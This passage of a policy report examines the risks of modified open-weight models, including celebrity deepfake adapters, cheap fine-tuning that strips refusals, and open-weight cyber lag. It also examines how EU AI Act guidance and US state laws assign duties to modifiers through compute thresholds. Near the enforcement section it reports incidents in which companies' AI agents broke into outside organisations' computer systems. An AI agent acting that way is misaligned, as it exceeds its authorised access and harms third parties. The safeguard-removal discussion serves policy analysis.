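Small modifiers already cause harm on a large scale through deepfakes of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied downloadable variants of image generators that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They relied on the names, labels and descriptions that uploaders had given their models, and made no images themselves.

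The researchers' main count covers Civitai, a site that hosts image models. They collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that the tag almost always meant realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, to learn whom they depicted. The variants came from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding rarely downloaded ones. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of those showed women. Most of the people in the 100 most downloaded celebrity models were actresses and musicians, but the wider collection also included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

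The count does not measure how many images people made, or how many were sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and less than 1% "nude", but Civitai bans suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid those tags. The count also leaves out models that people share privately. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the depicted person's consent in any model description they examined.

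According to the guides that Hawkins and colleagues found, making such a variant can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Even an H100 chip, running at the speed the European Commission assumes, would perform only about 4.5 × 10^17 operations in that time, less than a twenty-millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Any compute threshold low enough to cover these modifiers would also cover ordinary developers. Laws against making or sharing sexual images of people without their consent fit better because they apply regardless of the model's size.

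Uploads also depended on what the original developers released. They jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, which was easier to customise than earlier models. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Uploading was fairly concentrated. In total, 2,804 accounts uploaded all the celebrity models, and one account uploaded 975 of them.

### Compute as a first filter

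The compute a modifier adds is a poor guide to any of the harms described so far, because the data and the purpose matter far more. The start-up in the earlier example uses about 5,000 times as much compute as the hobbyist but may add less risk.

The compute used in the original training run is more informative, at least about catastrophic risks, because it roughly predicts what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer attention, and OpenAI's experiment lends some support to that view. If millions of dollars' worth of modification could not make gpt-oss much better at hacking, a regulator takes little risk by ignoring the far smaller sums that most developers spend modifying weak models.

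A cheap modification that weakens a model's refusals adds more risk when the original model is strong, because a weak model couldn't give much harmful help anyway. This is a reason to attach duties to the original release and, as Williams and colleagues propose, to modifiers who knowingly damage a strong model's safeguards.

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what the original model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer a question can typically make up for using about 100 times less in training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might sometimes match one trained with 10^26. The user pays for the extra compute with every question, which limits large-scale misuse. The extra compute also does not always help. Wallace and colleagues tried one version of this approach on their biology tests and saw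 no improvement.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

How much harm a modified model could do depends heavily on how capable the best open-weight models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag behind closed models, measured from the date a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Government testers at CAISI have found longer delays. Their April 2026 test put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier (dig.watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). They later judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, to be about as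 capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier.

For cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which published the result in its newsletter in October 2026.

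| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| dig.watch, reporting CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 months |

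The figures come from different tests, so they do not show a steady trend. They also leave out models that labs have not released. When the frontier is moving fast, even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 three months later, it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20.

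Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's modified gpt-oss had failed a different set of network exercises a year earlier. The reassuring gpt-oss results therefore come from a model that others have since overtaken, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare, since nobody can recall an open-weight model or restore its safeguards after release.

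### What researchers have not measured

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have tested its resistance to hostile fine-tuning and reported the results before release. People outside the companies therefore can't tell how much more dangerous modification could make today's leading open-weight models, which are considerably stronger than gpt-oss.

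The tests are also imperfect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that the methods for assessing misuse are immature and that testers often keep the details secret. Secrecy may keep dangerous information from spreading, but it prevents others from checking or comparing the results. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that someone could carry out an attack.

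Experiments have shown that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but they have not shown how often this happens among the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face each day. This may be the largest gap in the evidence for a law about small developers. A host could measure this by running the same refusal test on a sample of new derivatives and on the models they came from. Hossain and colleagues have published software that can run such tests on models from Hugging Face.

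## How EU law treats fine-tuners and open-weight releases

Fine-tuning that takes little compute can remove a model's safeguards, but under EU law, whether a fine-tuner has duties depends mainly on how much compute the fine-tuning used. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, almost no one who modifies a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model takes on the original developer's duties. A small firm can still acquire duties for reasons that have little to do with the scale of its project, such as when the original developer hasn't disclosed how much compute it used or when the firm builds a product for a sensitive purpose like hiring.

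### The duties of model providers

The Act's duties for GPAI models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes free releases and releases by developers outside the EU. But the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who shares a model may be outside it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indicator, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP but raised it because several of the smaller models it had used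 as examples were non-commercial research projects. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might exceed it.

Article 53 gives every provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

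Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an estimated 11 providers worldwide had models above the threshold in April 2025. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already made the model safe.

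Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack. These duties continue after release, for the model's whole life.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, so a firm that builds on an older model may have to wait for that model's documentation.

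### When a modifier becomes a provider

The preamble to the Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes that model's provider. The European Commission says this happens only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses whether the fine-tuning took more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

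An earlier draft set fixed compute thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, anyone who added more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP to a GPAI model would have become a provider, with a higher threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The start-up in the earlier example, which continued training a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, would have used about 70 times the lower threshold. Under the final test, it is well below the threshold, provided it knows how much compute the original developer used.

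If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold: one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. These are the thresholds that would apply if the original model had only just qualified for its category. An ordinary GPAI model may have used anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, so the fixed threshold can be up to 100 times lower than one based on the model's actual compute.

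| Case | Compute added | Line if the original compute is known | Fallback line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the hobbyist | At most 4.2 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Below both |
| B, the start-up | 2.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Below the first, above the second |
| C, the travel company | Tiny beside the original | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below both |

The start-up's legal status thus depends on whether another company chose to publish the figure. The same project uses a tenth of the start-up's allowance if the figure is available and about six times the allowance if it isn't.

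In practice, the start-up can often avoid the fallback. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so the missing number is usually the amount of training data. In the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the parameter count P is the same for both training runs, so it cancels out when the start-up's compute is divided by the original developer's. The start-up therefore stays below the line if the original developer used more than 1.5 trillion tokens, three times as many as the start-up did, and the developer actually used 15 trillion.

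A rough figure in the original developer's paper for the size of the training data would settle the matter. If the developer published nothing, the start-up might still be confident that the total was above 1.5 trillion tokens, because recent models of this size are usually trained on far more. But the guidelines call for an estimate accurate to within 30%, and they do not specify whether a conservative lower bound is acceptable.

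### What a relative test allows

A one-third test lets people who modify large models do much more before they become providers. At the rate that Pistillo and Villalobos use, about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the start-up could spend roughly $2 million on training before reaching the threshold. The travel company, which starts from a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, could spend about $67 million. A modifier subject to the lower fallback would reach its threshold after spending about $33,000.

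The European Commission defends this as equal treatment. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model has more parameters, so a fixed compute threshold would let someone modifying a small model use far more data than someone modifying a large one.

The test treats modifiers the same regardless of a model's parameter count, but it allows more further training of models that were originally trained on more data. Two examples in the Commission's annex show this. One model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the other has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. By the formula, someone could train the first on 12 trillion more tokens before becoming a provider, but the second on only 4 trillion.

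A more serious objection is that the test is most permissive for the strongest models, whose safeguards matter most, even though removing safeguards takes far less compute than any of these thresholds. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no modification at the time significantly changed a model's systemic risk. That assumption is hard to reconcile with later findings about safeguards, although most of the tests used small models that would not have systemic risk.

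Under the legal criterion, a significant change in a model's systemic risk is enough to make the modifier a provider. Compute is only an indicator of that change, and the guidelines provide for case-by-case assessment. A fine-tuner who deliberately stripped the safeguards from a frontier model could therefore become its provider after a day's training. However, the European Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third of the original compute. A small firm can reasonably rely on this for now, but a court would not have to follow it.

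The final guidelines also dropped a rule about models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a lab trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company added 1.5 × 10^24, the total would exceed the threshold of 10^25, and under the draft the second company would have had all the systemic-risk duties. Under the final guidelines it apparently has none, because it added only a sixth of the original compute.

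The lab itself could not use this route. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including work that others do on the provider's behalf. A lab would therefore probably gain nothing by handing its fine-tuning to a subsidiary, the tactic that Williams and colleagues feared. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a lab's API, the Commission would look at who controls the weights to decide whether the customer or the lab modified it.

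The test is hard to apply to some common practices. Hobbyists often merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. For a merged model, the guidelines count the compute that trained both sets of weights, but they leave unclear whether the second model's training also counts as compute "used for the modification". They also leave unclear whether a student distilled from someone else's model is a new model or a modified one. If it is new, its developer becomes a provider at 10^23 FLOP. A student with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would stay just under that threshold.

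### What a modifier has to do above and below the line

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose AI model has duties only for what it changed. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the European Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties for the whole model. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The table also includes the exemption for free and open-source releases.

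| Duty | Original provider | Modifier above the line | Either, under a free and open-source licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Whole model | Modification only | None |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Whole model | Modification only | None |
| Copyright policy | All training data | New training data | Still applies |
| Summary of training content | All training data | New training data | Still applies |
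| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Systemic-risk duties | If the model has systemic risk | In full, if the original model has systemic risk | No exemption from any duty |

If the start-up falls under the fallback, it has to document its own training run and account for its own 500 billion tokens, which is manageable if it has kept good records. Copyright could be the hardest part if it collected its text from the web, because its copyright policy must include a way to respect owners who have reserved their rights.

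The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a model modified below the one-third threshold. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. That would give labs a reason to restrict fine-tuning in their licences. Orrick also sees an exception, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, for a modifier who puts the changed model on the market under its own name or trademark. Most fine-tuners who publish a model give it a name of their own, so if a court accepted the exception, the threshold would protect far fewer of them than the Commission intends.

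A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying it. Some developers outside the EU clearly exclude the EU from where their model may be distributed or used. If a firm builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. No compute test applies, and the rule that limits a modifier's duties to its own changes doesn't help a firm that may have made none. A small developer should therefore check the licence for territorial limits before choosing a model.

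### The exemption for open-source releases

The exemption for open releases removes the documentation duties and the need to appoint a representative, on the reasoning that an open release already provides most of the information. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since published weights reveal little about that data.

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer must publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Developers may require credit, and they may bar uses that pose a serious risk to public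 safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission interprets this broadly, to include:

- free academic use combined with paid commercial use;
- support contracts that a user must buy to get access;
- offering the model only on the developer's own site, if the site charges or carries paid advertising;
- collecting personal data in return for access, except where this is strictly for security.

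A developer can sell optional support or a premium version as long as the free model remains fully usable. Sales between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, do not count as charging. The start-up could put its weights on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, sell hosting to customers who want it, and keep the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it kept the weights private and sold access.

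The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a lab that releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as one that keeps its model closed.

The exemption disadvantages derivative developers because it relieves the makers of most smaller open-weight models of the duty to inform firms that build on those models. Even without the exemption, the Act might not give these developers the training-compute figure they need. The European Commission's published answers list training compute among the things a provider must document for the authorities, but not among the things it must tell firms that build on the model. The fallback therefore penalises modifiers for missing a figure that the Act does not entitle them to see. The Commission could remove most of this problem by requiring every provider to publish one line stating its training compute.

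### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, and the strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that schools use to assess students. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and have the system assessed before selling it. These duties depend on the system's purpose, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. If the hobbyist spent a day fine-tuning a model to rank job applicants and then sold the result as a recruitment tool, all of these duties would apply.

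Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applications could become a provider in this way without training a model.

Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, whether a system is high-risk depends on both its use and how its provider describes it. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision, while one that looks for discriminatory language in job advertisements is not. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat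 those uses as part of its purpose. A small firm that advertises its assistant as good for every task may therefore take on high-risk duties by accident. It can avoid them by clearly ruling out such uses in its instructions and marketing, which costs almost nothing.

Labs can use the same technique to pass responsibility on. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the part of Article 25 about cooperation. When a new provider takes over a system, the original one stops being its provider but must supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lab can therefore avoid them by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and a small firm that ignores that sentence takes on all the provider's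 duties without any right to the lab's help.

Another paragraph of the article is more useful to small firms. It requires anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of GPAI models are not, even when they release the weights for free. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. It is unclear how the written agreement will work for open-weight models, because a lab whose model has thousands of users has no contract with most of them beyond the licence.

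### Delays and relief for smaller companies

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

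The Omnibus also extended some concessions to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) but have fewer than 750 staff. SMEs and small mid-caps may both use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system, and assessors must accept it. Both can also scale their quality-management systems to their size. SMEs without partner or linked companies can simplify some parts of those systems further, which previously only microenterprises could do. With the extension to mid-caps, a firm that outgrows SME status faces a smaller jump in duties.

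ACT is an industry association that had lobbied for changes. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of its members' concerns but argues that gaps remain. One of the largest gaps for derivative developers is that the relief concerns high-risk systems. Apart from adding a ban on nudification apps, the Omnibus mostly adjusted the rules for systems and did not change GPAI providers' duties or the fines for breaking them.

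For most breaches of the rules on systems, the maximum fine for an SME is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. For breaches of the GPAI rules, it is whichever is higher, for companies of every size. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000 under the first rule and €15 million under the second. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the breach, so a small modifier is very unlikely to face the maximum. Still, a start-up of that size, if unsure whether the fallback applies to it, has to consider a theoretical penalty of more than seven times its annual turnover.

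The transparency rules were delayed less. Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to inform people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The travel company has this duty for its booking assistant, although it has no duties as a model provider. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output in a way that software can detect. Those already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

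The European Commission dates its guidelines on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown dates them to 2026, which could suggest a revision, but the compute threshold and open-source exemption it describes match the July 2025 text. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines as it gains experience, and that more developers who modify models may reach the one-third compute threshold as they use more compute.

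### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking the GPAI rules during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office plans to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

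Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, adds that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not published a training summary or joined the office's voluntary discussions.

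OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, links these requests to incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

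None of these accounts mentions a fine, or a request to a company that became a provider by modifying someone else's model. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, clearly more than the handful of frontier labs, and the questions about training summaries concern a duty that also applies to small open-source providers. But TIC's en la Web stresses that the requests were for companies that develop or release models, not for small businesses that build on them.

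The AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints from firms that build on GPAI models. A start-up could use it to report a lab that withholds required documentation. The start-up probably could not use it to find out how much compute the lab used in training, which it would need to know to determine whether it is a provider itself.

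## How US law treats fine-tuners and open-weight releases

Frontier laws in three US states apply a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas the EU compares a modifier's compute with that of the original model. The state laws also impose their heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. Almost all small developers are therefore exempt, including the hobbyist and the start-up, whose original model used only 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It is unclear whether the laws cover a developer that fine-tunes a model above the threshold, as the travel company does, because they do not settle whose compute counts.

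### SB 1047 and its threshold for fine-tuning

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning more explicitly than any US law since. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original lab would have kept the legal duties.

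The bill required the lab to take reasonable care before release that neither its model nor the derivatives would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The lab also had to be able to shut down the model and every derivative under its control. Lawfare lists outside audits and liability for catastrophic harm among the bill's other main features. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, the bill as first written would even have required developers to determine before release that a model lacked hazardous capabilities.

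Under SB 1047, the travel company would have had no duties because it did so little fine-tuning, and the lab would have been responsible for the result. This is close to the second option that Williams and colleagues describe, in which labs must anticipate what others do to their models. This approach benefits small modifiers as long as labs keep releasing models for them to modify. The bill's shutdown duty made some allowance for open weights by covering only derivatives the lab controlled, but its duty of reasonable care made no such allowance.

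The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would also have become stricter as training compute grew. It equals 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Lawfare, he thought it would place a blanket restriction on all applications of frontier AI. His veto message also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. The law he signed a year later still kept the 10^26 threshold, and it narrowed coverage further by adding a test of company size.

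### Three state laws with two levels of duty

That law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

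| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size test for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Duties on every frontier developer | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Transparency and incident reports |
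| Extra duties on large frontier developers | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus registration with a state office | Safety framework; independent audits from 2028 |

In California, a company's size matters only if it counts as a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the report's contents: the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way for users to contact the developer. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and must not punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

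The report is not much work for a small firm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that it can be part of a larger document such as a model card. Careful developers on Hugging Face already write most of what the report requires.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and include summaries of their risk assessments in their transparency reports. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objects that these summaries are due every quarter even when nothing has changed. SB 53's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only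 to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that neglects its transparency report faces no fine under the Act.

The revenue test adds together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a large corporation buys a ten-person start-up, the start-up could move into the upper level the following year without training anything new.

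These rules concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The celebrity image models that Hawkins and colleagues counted fall well outside this definition, and separate laws on sexual imagery deal with them.

### Whose compute counts

SB 53's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, contain two clauses that point in different directions.

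One provision defines a frontier model and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts no matter who carried it out, the travel company's fine-tuned model is a frontier model, and the company looks like a frontier developer. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would be a large frontier developer.

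The other clause defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The travel company used almost none. On this reading, the rule about adding up compute stops a lab from splitting one long training run into stages that each stay below 10^26, but does not apply to people who start from someone else's model.

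*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) focuses on the definition of the model and says the statute seems to count the original training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the compute test as cumulative, but a cumulative total could be the total for one company. The words "the person has used" seem to favour this narrower reading, because they would otherwise add nothing. But they also refer back to the definition of a frontier model, and therefore to the rule that counts the original run, so a court could adopt either reading.

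Curl's example of the broad reading is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb built a customer service system by fine-tuning a Qwen model above the threshold, it might technically become a large frontier developer, although its business does not involve advancing AI. It would then have to publish a framework on risks such as help with biological weapons. The duty is less absurd if the fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, but under SB 53 the duty does not depend on whether it has.

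On this reading, a three-person firm that fine-tuned the travel company's original model would also be a frontier developer, though not a large one. It would have to produce the transparency report and any incident reports. There is no minimum contribution, so an afternoon's training on a single chip would be enough. Under the EU's one-third test, the same firm would be far below the threshold.

The narrow reading would leave some powerful models uncovered. Curl says that Cursor (coding tools), Harvey (legal AI) and Character.AI (chatbots) could deploy models at or near the frontier by fine-tuning open weights, while avoiding the law. A more troubling case is a company that takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model has had 1.4 × 10^26 operations of training, but nobody would have any duties for it because neither developer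 used more than 10^26. The extra training would cost around $50 million, which large firms could easily afford but small ones could not.

Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This would help the travel company, but it might not help the three-person firm, whose only business is AI, unless "substantial" refers to the amount of money involved rather than AI's share of the company's business. A minimum contribution would protect both. SB 1047 had one, and so do the EU's guidelines. If California counted the original run only for modifiers who added, say, 15% or more to it, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, the travel company and the three-person firm would be exempt, but the company adding 5 × 10^25 would not.

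Officials may not be able to make either change alone. Curl writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition. But Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* says the department recommends updates each year, which leaves the decision to the legislature. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, could also say which reading he will follow. Curl notes that New York has the same problem because the RAISE Act also relies on compute.

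### Which open-weight models pass 10^26

How much this matters depends on how many open-weight models are above the threshold, and developers often do not publish their models' training compute. Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed the figure for Qwen, so fine-tuners and regulators have to guess. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's fallback for missing figures, and it does not require transparency reports to include training compute.

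The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives a rough answer for some models. The Qwen model that Thomson Reuters retrained uses about 17 billion parameters at a time. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.7 × 10^10) ≈ 9.8 × 10^14 tokens

or about 980 trillion. The larger of the two training sets in the European Commission's examples has 36 trillion. With that amount, the Qwen model would have used about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold. If Airbnb fine-tuned a model of this kind, it would have no duties under SB 53 on either reading.

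Models that use all their parameters for every token come closer to 10^26 operations. Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model, a 405-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach 10^26, and many recent open-weight models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token.

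These estimates cover only pretraining. Newer models also go through long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Outsiders can rarely tell how much compute this takes, but it counts towards the 10^26 threshold. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 may therefore be closer to the threshold than their parameter counts suggest, and some may have passed it.

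For now, a small firm worried about SB 53 can easily avoid it by starting from one of the many open-weight models trained with clearly fewer than 10^26 operations. The firm gives up little if it is building a booking assistant, but more if it needs the most capable model available. The choice will become harder as developers release larger models.

### Distillation

SB 53's definitions do not mention distillation. A student model has its own parameters, so training one is not a modification of the teacher, and on the ordinary meaning of the words, only the student's own training counts toward the compute threshold. A student with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach about one sixteenth of that threshold.

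Curl worries that a company could train a large teacher model, distil it into a small model with frontier abilities, and release only the small one. A lab that did this would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and its framework would still have to cover the teacher, including the lab's internal use of it. But the small model, the one the public would use, would need no transparency report. An outside company that distilled the same teacher through an API would have no duties.

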